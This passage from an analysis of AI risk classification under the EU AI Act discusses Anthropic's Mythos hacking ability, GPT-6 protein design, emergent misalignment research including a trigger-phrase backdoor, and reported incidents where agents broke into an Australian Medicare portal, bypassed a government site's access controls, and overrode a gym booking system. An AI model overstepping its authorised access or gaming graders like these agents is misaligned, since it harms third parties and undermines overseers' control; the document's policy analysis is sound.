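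An intent test would have missed this ability at the planning stage, because Anthropic could honestly have written that the model was for coding and reasoning, without mentioning hacking. After the tests, Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations for finding flaws in their own code, so the stated purpose then included the ability. But an updated purpose leads to strict oversight only if the law lists that use, and Annex III does not list finding software flaws in general. The EU would have to rely on its separate tier for the most capable models.

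A consequence test would have worked for Mythos Preview because Anthropic tested the model's cybersecurity capabilities, among many others, and reported the results in its system card. A developer that tested only essay writing might have released an identical model to everyone. The result also depends on how much effort testers put in. The British institute allowed the model 100 million tokens per attempt at the company network, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. A regulator with a tenth of that budget could have put the same model in a lower-risk class.

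Developers now routinely test for this ability. OpenAI tested its later model GPT-6 Astra without the usual safeguards, and it scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI rated Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Because the benchmark can't measure progress beyond a perfect score, testers will need harder ones to classify the next model.

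### Protein design by a general-purpose model

Biologists normally design new proteins with specialised AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can do it by reasoning and writing code.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%, though in a different experiment.

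GPT-6 did better when it started from an existing protein. In a second experiment, it rewrote the binding loops of six *nanobodies*, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) attached to their targets. In a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required structure, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. No laboratory has confirmed the results of this test.

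Suppose a law put software sold for designing proteins in a strict class. The law would cover a product built on RFdiffusion but miss GPT-6, even though their abilities overlap. OpenAI's announcement might bring GPT-6 under the law, because Article 3(12) of the AI Act counts a provider's promotional statements as evidence of purpose. A company that found the same ability and did not announce it would have a narrower stated purpose than one that did. An intent test could therefore discourage developers from telling the public what their models can do.

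This ability may not have been a surprise. OpenAI reported that the models were general-purpose, but their training could still have included biology. Outsiders had also tested for related skills months earlier. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests, and SecureBio found that the model excelled at carrying out protein design workflows. A consequence-based regulator could have used that result as an early warning, though attaching a protein to a target is far from making a medicine or a weapon.

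### Bad conduct after narrow training

A developer can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans.

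The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions. An open-weight coding model with the same training gave such answers about 5% of the time. In an extended version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%.

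The researchers also varied the training examples. A model trained on secure code gave no bad answers, and a model trained on examples in which users asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class gave them only very rarely. The code alone therefore can't explain the change. The model's behaviour also depended on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user or helping with a lesson.

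In another variant, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. This model gave bad answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. Testers who didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

These were deliberate experiments with unusual training data, and a bad answer to a philosophical question harms nobody by itself. But businesses often train models further for a narrow job. Such a business could state the model's purpose accurately, test it thoroughly on that job, and still miss a change in how it behaves on other tasks.

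### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to find information about public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

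OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, using an address for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held no sensitive data. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

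It was one of 19 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another, in which a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model's written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. Commenting on a separate break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, Yoshua Bengio said that if a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model and makes similar cheating more likely.

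Bengio's explanation concerns intent in the sense of a system's built-in objective. OpenAI didn't want its agents to break into websites, and the task as written didn't require it, but the training may have rewarded agents for getting data by any means the grader failed to notice. A regulator could inspect the grader for this problem, but looking at the stated purpose, research into public spending, would not have revealed it.

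OpenAI's agent did the damage during internal training and evaluation, so a capability test just before release would have come too late. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not have helped either, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on a system before it reaches the market.

Grading the agent by what it was connected to would have worked better. Anyone could have seen that an agent with live internet access could reach other people's computers, without predicting that it would attack a Medicare portal. OpenAI followed the same logic in its remedy, blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extending its monitoring for misbehaviour to all such runs. But a regulator who classified by internet access alone would put every web research agent in the strict class, because they all need that access to work.

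A smaller Australian case shows how the possible damage depends on what a system can access. ASD (2026), a notice from the country's cyber intelligence agency, describes an assistant whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the change. Like OpenAI's agent, the assistant completed its task in a way nobody had approved, but through the booking system it could disrupt only a gym's timetable.

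Intent still matters for recognising this kind of failure. Forlini defines misalignment as a model failing to follow instructions or doing things that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. A company that hires a security tester, for example, wants the tester to break into its network. An investigator therefore needs to know what people had authorised an agent to do before deciding whether it did something wrong.

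### Whether foreseeing an ability means intending it

Defenders of intent-based classification could object that unplanned abilities and misconduct are no longer surprising. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might emerge in larger models and be difficult to anticipate. CNAS (2026), an analysis from an American security think tank, states that no major US developer disputes that misalignment is real and unsolved. A company that trains a larger model anyway arguably accepts the results. If accepting a result counts as intending it, an intent test would cover Mythos Preview after all.

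Criminal law partly supports this argument. In *Woollin* (1998), a murder case, Britain's House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if the defendant's actions were virtually certain to cause it and the defendant knew this. German law sets a lower bar with *dolus eventualis*, under which a person can intend a result by recognising that it is possible and accepting it.

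The answer depends on how specifically a developer has to foresee the result. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers expected surprises but couldn't say what they would be, and that is too vague for the English standard. Today a company that trains a stronger coding model can be nearly certain that the model will also be better at hacking. The company might therefore meet even the English standard for that ability, though not for any particular attack, which someone would have to carry out.

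The case for attributing intent is weaker for conduct than for capabilities. OpenAI had reason to expect that some agents would cheat, but not that this one would break into a Medicare portal. It also didn't accept the result in any ordinary sense, since the breach embarrassed the company and gained it almost nothing. Carelessness is a more reasonable charge, because OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. A basic hacking offence in the federal Criminal Code requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, so it fits this case badly.

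Treating foresight as intent would also remove the distinctions that an intent test relies on. The AI Act separates reasonably foreseeable misuse from the intended purpose, but if providers were taken to intend everything they could predict, nothing would count as foreseeable misuse. Almost every large model would count as intended for almost every purpose, so the test would no longer distinguish between them. If only actual foresight counted, a company could limit its duties by not investigating its own models. The FDA avoided this incentive with its 2021 rule on off-label use.

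Legislators can instead base duties on what was foreseeable, without calling it intent. The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images does this for providers whose systems lack reasonable safeguards. A similar rule could require anyone who trains a more capable coding model to test it for hacking ability before using it internally. The duty would depend on what a careful developer would have expected, so a company couldn't avoid it by choosing not to investigate.

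Such a rule can only cover abilities and behaviour that somebody has already thought of. Before 2025, it would not have required a test for emergent misalignment, because even the researchers who discovered it had not expected it.

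## Repurposing after release

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the loss to guidance software reused from an older rocket, Ariane 4. The software had never failed this way before. It became dangerous because it was now flying on a different rocket, not because it had gained new abilities.

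The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's motion. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. A normal realignment took 45 minutes or more. Engineers used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

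While it ran, the function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with an upper limit. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error in conversions like this. To keep the computer's workload down, they protected only four. They left this one and two others unprotected because they reasoned that each was physically bounded or would stay well below the limit. The velocity number stayed below it on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, failed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

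The two rockets flew different paths, and the original reasoning about safe values held only for Ariane 4's. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no one tested the unit against it. Lions concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. Comparing the unit's purpose on the two rockets or grading the severity of a failure would not have revealed the problem, because the unit reported the rocket's movements on both, and losing guidance destroys either one.

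The inquiry recommended that engineers state every restriction on a component's use and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. Both steps are necessary because the original maker knows the product's limits, while the new user knows the conditions it will face. A rule on repurposing therefore has to specify who must act and ensure they get the information they need.

### How a customer becomes a provider

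Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original company is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change to the one it licensed. (Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.)

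The hospital in the running example bought an assistant for drafting documents, and its emergency staff now ask the assistant which patient a doctor should see first. Suppose the maker's documents all limit it to drafting, so it was outside the high-risk class when the hospital bought it. (If the maker had advertised it for any task, it might already have been high-risk under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines.)

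The new use is clearly high-risk. The European Commission gives systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments as an example, even if they make no clinical assessment. A system that does assess patients may also be a medical device, in which case it has to comply with medical device law and may be high-risk through the product route instead.

It is less clear whether the hospital has changed the assistant's purpose. It has if managers write a triage procedure around the assistant or the IT department adds a button that ranks everyone in the waiting room, but it may not have if three nurses paste in notes on busy nights without telling anyone. In a similar case, Schnurr finds it uncertain whether an employer becomes a provider when its human resources staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

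A low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers, while a high one would give a hospital a reason not to find out what its staff do. The FDA tried to avoid a similar incentive in its rule on off-label use. Schnurr wants official guidance to cover uses that develop gradually through staff's everyday actions. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### What the hospital would need from the maker

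As a provider, the hospital would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, arrange human oversight and show that its rankings are accurate. It can do little of this without the maker's help. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows the text with the July 2026 amendments, which specify three kinds of help that an original provider owes a new one, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
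- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The hospital might ask whether the assistant misses details in long notes or ranks patients differently when a nurse pastes their notes in a different order. It would also want a version that the maker won't change during testing, so it could run several hundred past cases through it and compare the rankings with what happened to the patients.

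The assistant's maker may not have all of this information, because it built the product on another company's model. The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems with those models. But even a complete description of the model wouldn't show how well it ranks this hospital's patients. The hospital would have to test that on its own records.

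The original provider owes no help, however, if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 12 encourages providers to rule out high-risk uses in all their documents, so the wording that keeps the drafting assistant out of the strict class could also free the provider from helping the hospital. The hospital would then know its emergency department's conditions but not the assistant's limits.

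The exception is fair to the maker, which never agreed to supply a triage product and shouldn't have to support one just because a customer ignored its terms. The lack of documentation may also persuade a careful hospital to buy a proper triage system, but it doesn't help patients if the staff keep using the product for triage.

The maker may still have to help under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. Schnurr points out that paragraph 4 has no exception for suppliers who prohibited high-risk use, so it is unclear whether a maker that escapes the other duty still has this one. The Act also does not appear to require the hospital to tell the maker that it has changed the purpose, so the maker may not know that anyone needs a warning.

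### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

A hospital might also train the underlying model further on its own records. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is further training that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

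Few companies come close to this. The example model from earlier, with 100 billion parameters, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 3 × 10²⁴. If the hospital trained it further on 100 million tokens of medical notes, the same rule of thumb gives

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{8} = 6 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

That is 1/50,000 of the threshold. If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the threshold, but expected more to meet it as companies use more compute to modify models. A company whose modification meets the threshold has to document only that modification, unless the model is in the systemic-risk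 tier.

The hospital could therefore be the provider of a high-risk triage system without being the provider of the model inside it. Article 25(1)(c) depends on what the system is for, even if nobody changes its code, whereas the one-third criterion depends only on how much further training someone does.

The criterion spares small companies from documenting a whole model when they have only adjusted it slightly, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed. Research on emergent misalignment showed that a small amount of narrow training can change how a model answers unrelated questions. A hospital that trains a model on its own records should test it again, however little computation the training used.

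### Who is responsible for a combination of systems

Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery for each patient. The second uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set how easily alarms go off on the ward. The fourth helps allocate beds, based partly on the third system's output.

The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may get worse because the third vendor tested its system with the old estimates. As on Ariane 5, the part that fails is unchanged but receives different inputs. Nobody has given any system a new purpose, and a planned update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. Article 25 may therefore not make anyone responsible for checking the combination.

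Under paragraph 75 of the Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems count as a single system for classification if they form part of a more complex one and together materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 76 leaves room to exempt procedural or preparatory parts that are "genuinely separable" and do not materially influence individual cases. Paragraph 90 bars parts of such a combination from using the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks.

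The European Commission's stated reason is to prevent evasion. Suppose a company divides a hiring tool into three programs. One extracts each applicant's experience from a CV, another counts how many of the employer's requirements the applicant meets, and the last sorts the list. The company could argue that each program does only a narrow task, although together they rank the applicants. DLA Piper reads the draft as preventing companies from splitting functions this way to avoid the high-risk class. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons considers the treatment of modular systems one of the draft's more practically relevant clarifications.

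In its July consultation response, BSA objected that paragraph 75 of the draft treats the developer of one component as the developer of the whole system. BSA argued that this would make a firm that sells a harmless tool responsible for a customer's later decision to build it into a high-risk product. It wants the duty to stay with whoever creates the high-risk use, as under Article 25. It also complains that phrases such as "genuinely separable" and "material influence" have no clear limits and could cover an entire business process.

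Paragraph 75 supports only part of this objection. It classifies the combination as high-risk but does not make each component's maker the provider of the whole. BSA has a stronger case against paragraph 90, under which a component that belongs to such a combination loses its own exemption and is itself high-risk. The paragraph does not distinguish a company that designed the component for that combination from one that sold it separately without knowing how the customer would use it.

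Paragraph 78 supports a narrower reading. Under it, providers assess a system's intended use before they put it on the market, when the maker of a separate component can't know about a later combination. The Commission could settle the matter by stating that paragraph 90 applies to whoever assembles the parts, and to component makers only if they intended that combination. Paragraph 90 would still apply to the company with three hiring programs, because it designed them to work together.

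The problem is also narrower than BSA suggests. The exemption matters only for systems with a use on the Annex III list, so the maker of a general tool for finding duplicate records wouldn't need it unless they sold the tool specifically for recruitment. If a customer built the tool into a high-risk product, Article 25(4) would already require the tool's maker to agree with the customer on what information and access to provide.

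Like BSA, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe wants clarity about when a customer takes over the provider's duties, but it does not share BSA's resistance to a broad high-risk class. According to CADE, the group wants any system that materially influences decisions to stay in that class, even if it appears to meet one of the conditions for exemption. Paragraph 90 applies the same idea to combinations.

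Neither Article 25 nor paragraph 75 works well for an agent that ends up doing a high-risk task. Suppose 80 people apply for a job, and an office manager asks a general-purpose agent to fill eight interview slots. The agent reads the applications, picks eight people and invites them. It has done the work of a high-risk recruitment system, but its maker didn't sell it for recruitment and the manager didn't ask it to rank anyone. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their behaviour. Paragraph 75 covers agents only when their actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose.

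Grading the agent's risk by the systems it is connected to would avoid the argument about purpose. An agent that can read job applications and send invitations can reject applicants. The employer gave it that access and is in the best position to withdraw it or require approval before any invitation goes out. But an employer may give the agent access to a shared mailbox and forget that applications arrive there, so the agent's maker would also need to make such actions visible to the employer.

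### Car parts designed for assumed uses

Car-parts makers often have to design a component before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, lets them develop it as a *safety element out of context*, which means they design it for assumed conditions instead of a particular car.

A chip maker, for instance, might assume that its processor will control steering, that it needs safety level D, and that another device will cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the processor stops responding. It designs and tests the processor on that basis and records its assumptions in a safety manual. A carmaker that buys the processor must check each assumption against its own design. If the car's power cut-off takes 50 milliseconds, the carmaker has to analyse the difference. It might show that the delay is harmless, change the car's design, or ask for a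 different processor.

This procedure would have suited Ariane 5, because the supplier would have recorded the highest horizontal velocity its software could handle and the project would have compared that figure with the new trajectory. ISO 26262 requires the maker to state its assumptions in advance, whereas under Article 25(2) an original provider may have no obligations if it has prohibited high-risk uses. The carmaker also checks the part as a normal step in using it, so nobody first has to decide whether its purpose has changed.

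An AI company could similarly state that it had tested its assistant on English-language notes of up to 2,000 words, for summaries that a clinician would read in full. The hospital would see at once that ranking patients was outside those conditions. Such a statement would be more useful than a general ban on high-risk use, because the hospital would learn from it which evidence was missing.

The comparison has limits. A processor has relatively few properties that matter for safety, and engineers can express many of them as numbers. But nobody can list every assumption behind a language model's answers, and even its developer may not know which ones matter. The procedure also relies on an integrator with safety engineers, which a carmaker has but a small clinic that subscribes to an assistant online probably doesn't. The nurse who pastes in the notes may never see the manual.

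### Liability for foreseeable use

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider both how the maker presented the product and its *reasonably foreseeable use*. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

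Suppose the drafting assistant puts a man with a heart attack at the bottom of the list, and he dies. His family sues the maker, which says it sold the assistant only for drafting. The family replies that the maker sold it to hospitals, where staff would obviously paste in patients' notes, and that staff who asked for summaries were likely to ask which patient was most urgent too. A court could accept that this use was foreseeable and still decide that nobody is entitled to expect safe triage from a drafting tool. The maker's stated purpose would be evidence but would not decide the case on its own.

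The hospital could also be liable. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. A change of purpose can be a substantial modification if the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee it and it increases the risk. It is uncertain whether that covers a hospital that only asks an unchanged assistant new questions. If the hospital and the maker are both liable, the family can claim the full amount from either.

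BSA wants one identifiable company to be accountable for a high-risk system. This makes sense for testing before use, because if two companies were responsible, each might assume the other had done it. After an injury, however, the patient is better off with two companies to claim from. Liability also gives the maker a reason to think about foreseeable misuse when its product is outside the high-risk class and Article 9 doesn't apply.

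But liability can't replace classification. Liability doesn't require anyone to test the assistant before a claim arises, and the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data. An applicant unfairly rejected by a repurposed assistant would normally have no claim under the directive.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can state a purpose in the licence but can't enforce it once people have their own copies. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals. The stated purpose therefore shows what the developer intended but doesn't limit what people can do with the model.

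This is the main reason to classify open-weight models at release, which is the developer's last chance to test the model, add safeguards or keep the weights private. Article 25 relies on whoever changes the purpose to accept a provider's duties, and a person who downloads a model to attack a hospital will not do that. The developer may also be the only party with the money and expertise to test for dangerous abilities. These arguments count against the reported American exemption for open-weight models.

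Supporters of classification at use can reply that a model has no single purpose when its developer releases it. A regulator classifying it at that point would have to go by its abilities or its worst credible use, which would burden the developer over an attack that most users will never attempt. The hospital's triage system would still need its own tests, because a general test at release can't measure how the model performs on that hospital's patients.

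Open weights can also make those tests easier. The hospital can run the model on its own computers, keep patients' records there and prevent the model from changing during testing. Open weights also give the hospital much of the technical access that Article 25(2) would otherwise require a maker to provide.

The AI Act exempts many open-source models outside the systemic-risk tier from the duty to supply technical documentation to companies that build on them, so those companies may have less documentation. Yet the AI Act Service Desk text of Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models, from the written agreements required between suppliers and companies that build high-risk systems. The developer of an open general-purpose model therefore seems to need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies it has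 never heard of. Standard terms published with the weights might be a practical solution, and the Act lets the EU's AI Office recommend voluntary template terms for such contracts.

The case for classifying at release is strongest for abilities such as hacking. It is weaker for ranking patients, because the hospital is identifiable, has a reason to comply and knows the conditions in which the system will work. Even then, the hospital needs information that the developer has. If the developer discovers a year after release that the model misreads a common abbreviation in medical notes, it can publish a warning, but it has no list of the hospitals running the old weights.

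## Errors, evasion and rules that combine both tests

If regulators leave the hospital's triage assistant in the light class, nobody has to test it before patients depend on its rankings. If they put a small firm's minutes assistant in the strict class, the firm pays for tests that protect nobody. Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* describes both errors under the AI Act. When a company puts its system in too low a class, the law fails to address the risk and the company may face fines. When it chooses too high a class, it has to follow stricter rules than necessary.

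A regulator who regulates more systems will usually miss fewer dangerous ones but burden more harmless ones. To decide which test is better, the regulator has to know how often each test leads to these mistakes and how serious the mistakes are.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 AI systems, 50 could do severe harm. The intent test flags 80 systems for strict oversight, including 30 of the dangerous ones, so it misses 20 dangerous systems and burdens 50 harmless ones. The consequence test flags 200, including 45 of the dangerous ones, so it misses only 5 but burdens 155 harmless ones.

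Let *c* be the cost of overseeing one flagged system and *L* the average loss from a dangerous system that the test misses. If oversight always prevents the harm, the total costs are:

$$\text{intent: } 80c + 20L \qquad\qquad \text{consequence: } 200c + 5L$$

The consequence test flags 120 more systems and catches 15 more dangerous ones, so it is cheaper once *L* exceeds 120*c* / 15 = 8*c*. If its assessors are less skilled and catch only 35 dangerous systems among the 200 they flag, the extra 120 flags catch only 5 more, and *L* has to exceed 24*c*.

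*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, by appliedAI Institute for Europe, quotes an estimate for *c* from a 2021 study for the European Commission. The study put the first-year cost of compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. On those figures, 8*c* is €1.7 million to €2.6 million, and 24*c* is €5.2 million to €7.7 million. The estimate predates the final Act, and *c* should also include the cost of delays and of useful products that companies abandon.

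*L* is much harder to estimate because it is an average over all the dangerous systems that a test misses, and most of them may never hurt anyone. If only 1 in 100 caused harm, that one case would have to cost more than about €173 million to €255 million for *L* to pass the break-even point of 8*c*, above which the consequence test is cheaper. Oversight also won't prevent all harm, and if it prevented half, the break-even point would double to 16*c*.

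A regulator might also give a euro of harm more weight than a euro of compliance cost. *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, describes a principle of British safety law that requires companies to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain. Such a regulator might choose the consequence test even if *L* were somewhat below 8*c*.

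The number of dangerous systems that each test misses is the least certain quantity. To measure that number, researchers would have to examine systems that the test had cleared, and companies keep far fewer records on those. Studies of classification mostly show how many systems people flag and how often they are unsure, but not how often they are right.

### Classifying company systems under the AI Act

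appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) applied the draft AI Act to 106 systems for business functions such as accounting and marketing. (appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry.) It classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and considered one possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

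The draft classified systems clearly when its list named the task they performed. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. It was unclear whether a company acts on behalf of the police when the law requires it to look for money laundering. It was also unclear whether a program with a safety-critical function is still a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the program fails.

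Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, used a different list of German AI products and projects. They found that the Commission's 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of them, and that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. They warned that their list was not representative.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe repeated the exercise under the final Act with 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the risk class of each use that a start-up advertised, and two people checked the results. They could not classify 69 start-ups. The other 559 comprised 142 high-risk start-ups (25.4%), 147 with only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and 270 low-risk start-ups.

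The institute concludes that the high-risk share far exceeds the 5% to 15% that the Commission expected in 2021. However, the Commission's estimate was for applications, while the institute counted start-ups and gave each one the class of its riskiest use. The start-ups had 2,451 uses in all, or about four each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of start-ups would have at least one:

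$$1 - 0.93^{3.9} \approx 0.25$$

Uses within one company are probably similar, so the true share of uses may be higher than 7%, but the result doesn't contradict the Commission's estimate. The institute also didn't apply the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would have moved some systems out of the high-risk class.

Doubts about purpose remained even with the Act's final text and the larger sample. The institute points out that software that predicts when factory machines need repair may be low-risk, but the same approach could be high-risk for wind turbines, which may be critical infrastructure. A program that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may also be low-risk, but could become high-risk if it considers employees' characteristics.

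People who know their own product still find the test hard. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large company a web tool that led them through the AI Act's questions. Of the 67 who used it alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other EU product laws, which a user can't answer without knowing when each law requires an outside assessment. Employees were more confident when their system had a clear purpose, and struggled when it had many functions or was still in development.

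In an earlier round observed by researchers, several employees misread the questions about prohibited practices. The tool asked what their system was *intended* to do, but they answered by imagining how someone could misuse it. They had replaced an intent test with a consequence test without noticing, which often led to the wrong class. A company that wants to comply can therefore classify its system too strictly.

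### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

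The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because of how they describe their hiring process. Since outsiders can't see that process, they can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law, uses a tool the law doesn't cover, or uses no tool. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

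Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while an audit that shows bias could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

Later evidence is similar. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports in a search that ran until November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies are evading it.

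In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the comptroller's announcement, adds that the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

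The New York test depends on how much a tool influences a decision, so it is neither purely an intent test nor a consequence test. The AI Act's exemption for systems that don't "materially influence" decisions is hard to classify for the same reason. Gil Gasiola treats exempted systems as a separate risk level because they are still subject to requirements of their own, such as registration, which at least lets inspectors know where to look.

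The assumption in the example above that oversight prevents harm is optimistic. The New York law, for instance, requires employers to publish their audit results, but it does not require them to stop using the tool, however bad the results are.

### Staying out of the strict class

A company can evade an intent test by stating a narrow purpose for its product while selling it to everyone. This is easy if nobody compares its disclaimers with its marketing, but an inspector who does can prove the contradiction from the company's own documents. If the company narrows both its marketing and its product to match the stated purpose, it gives up some sales and may remove most of the danger, which is closer to compliance than evasion.

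A consequence test requires the company to forecast harm, and the company can choose which failures to study and how far to trace their effects. It might claim, for instance, that a backup would catch every error. An optimistic forecast is harder to disprove than a false claim in a brochure, because the inspector needs engineers who understand the system as well as the company's engineers do. Independent assessors would help if the regulator could find enough of them.

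Training compute is harder to misstate, but a developer can build a capable model without much of it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four kinds of technique that may let a developer stay below a threshold:

- training an existing model further
- reusing what another model has learned, for example through distillation
- enlarging a model that someone has already trained
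- spending more compute each time the model answers

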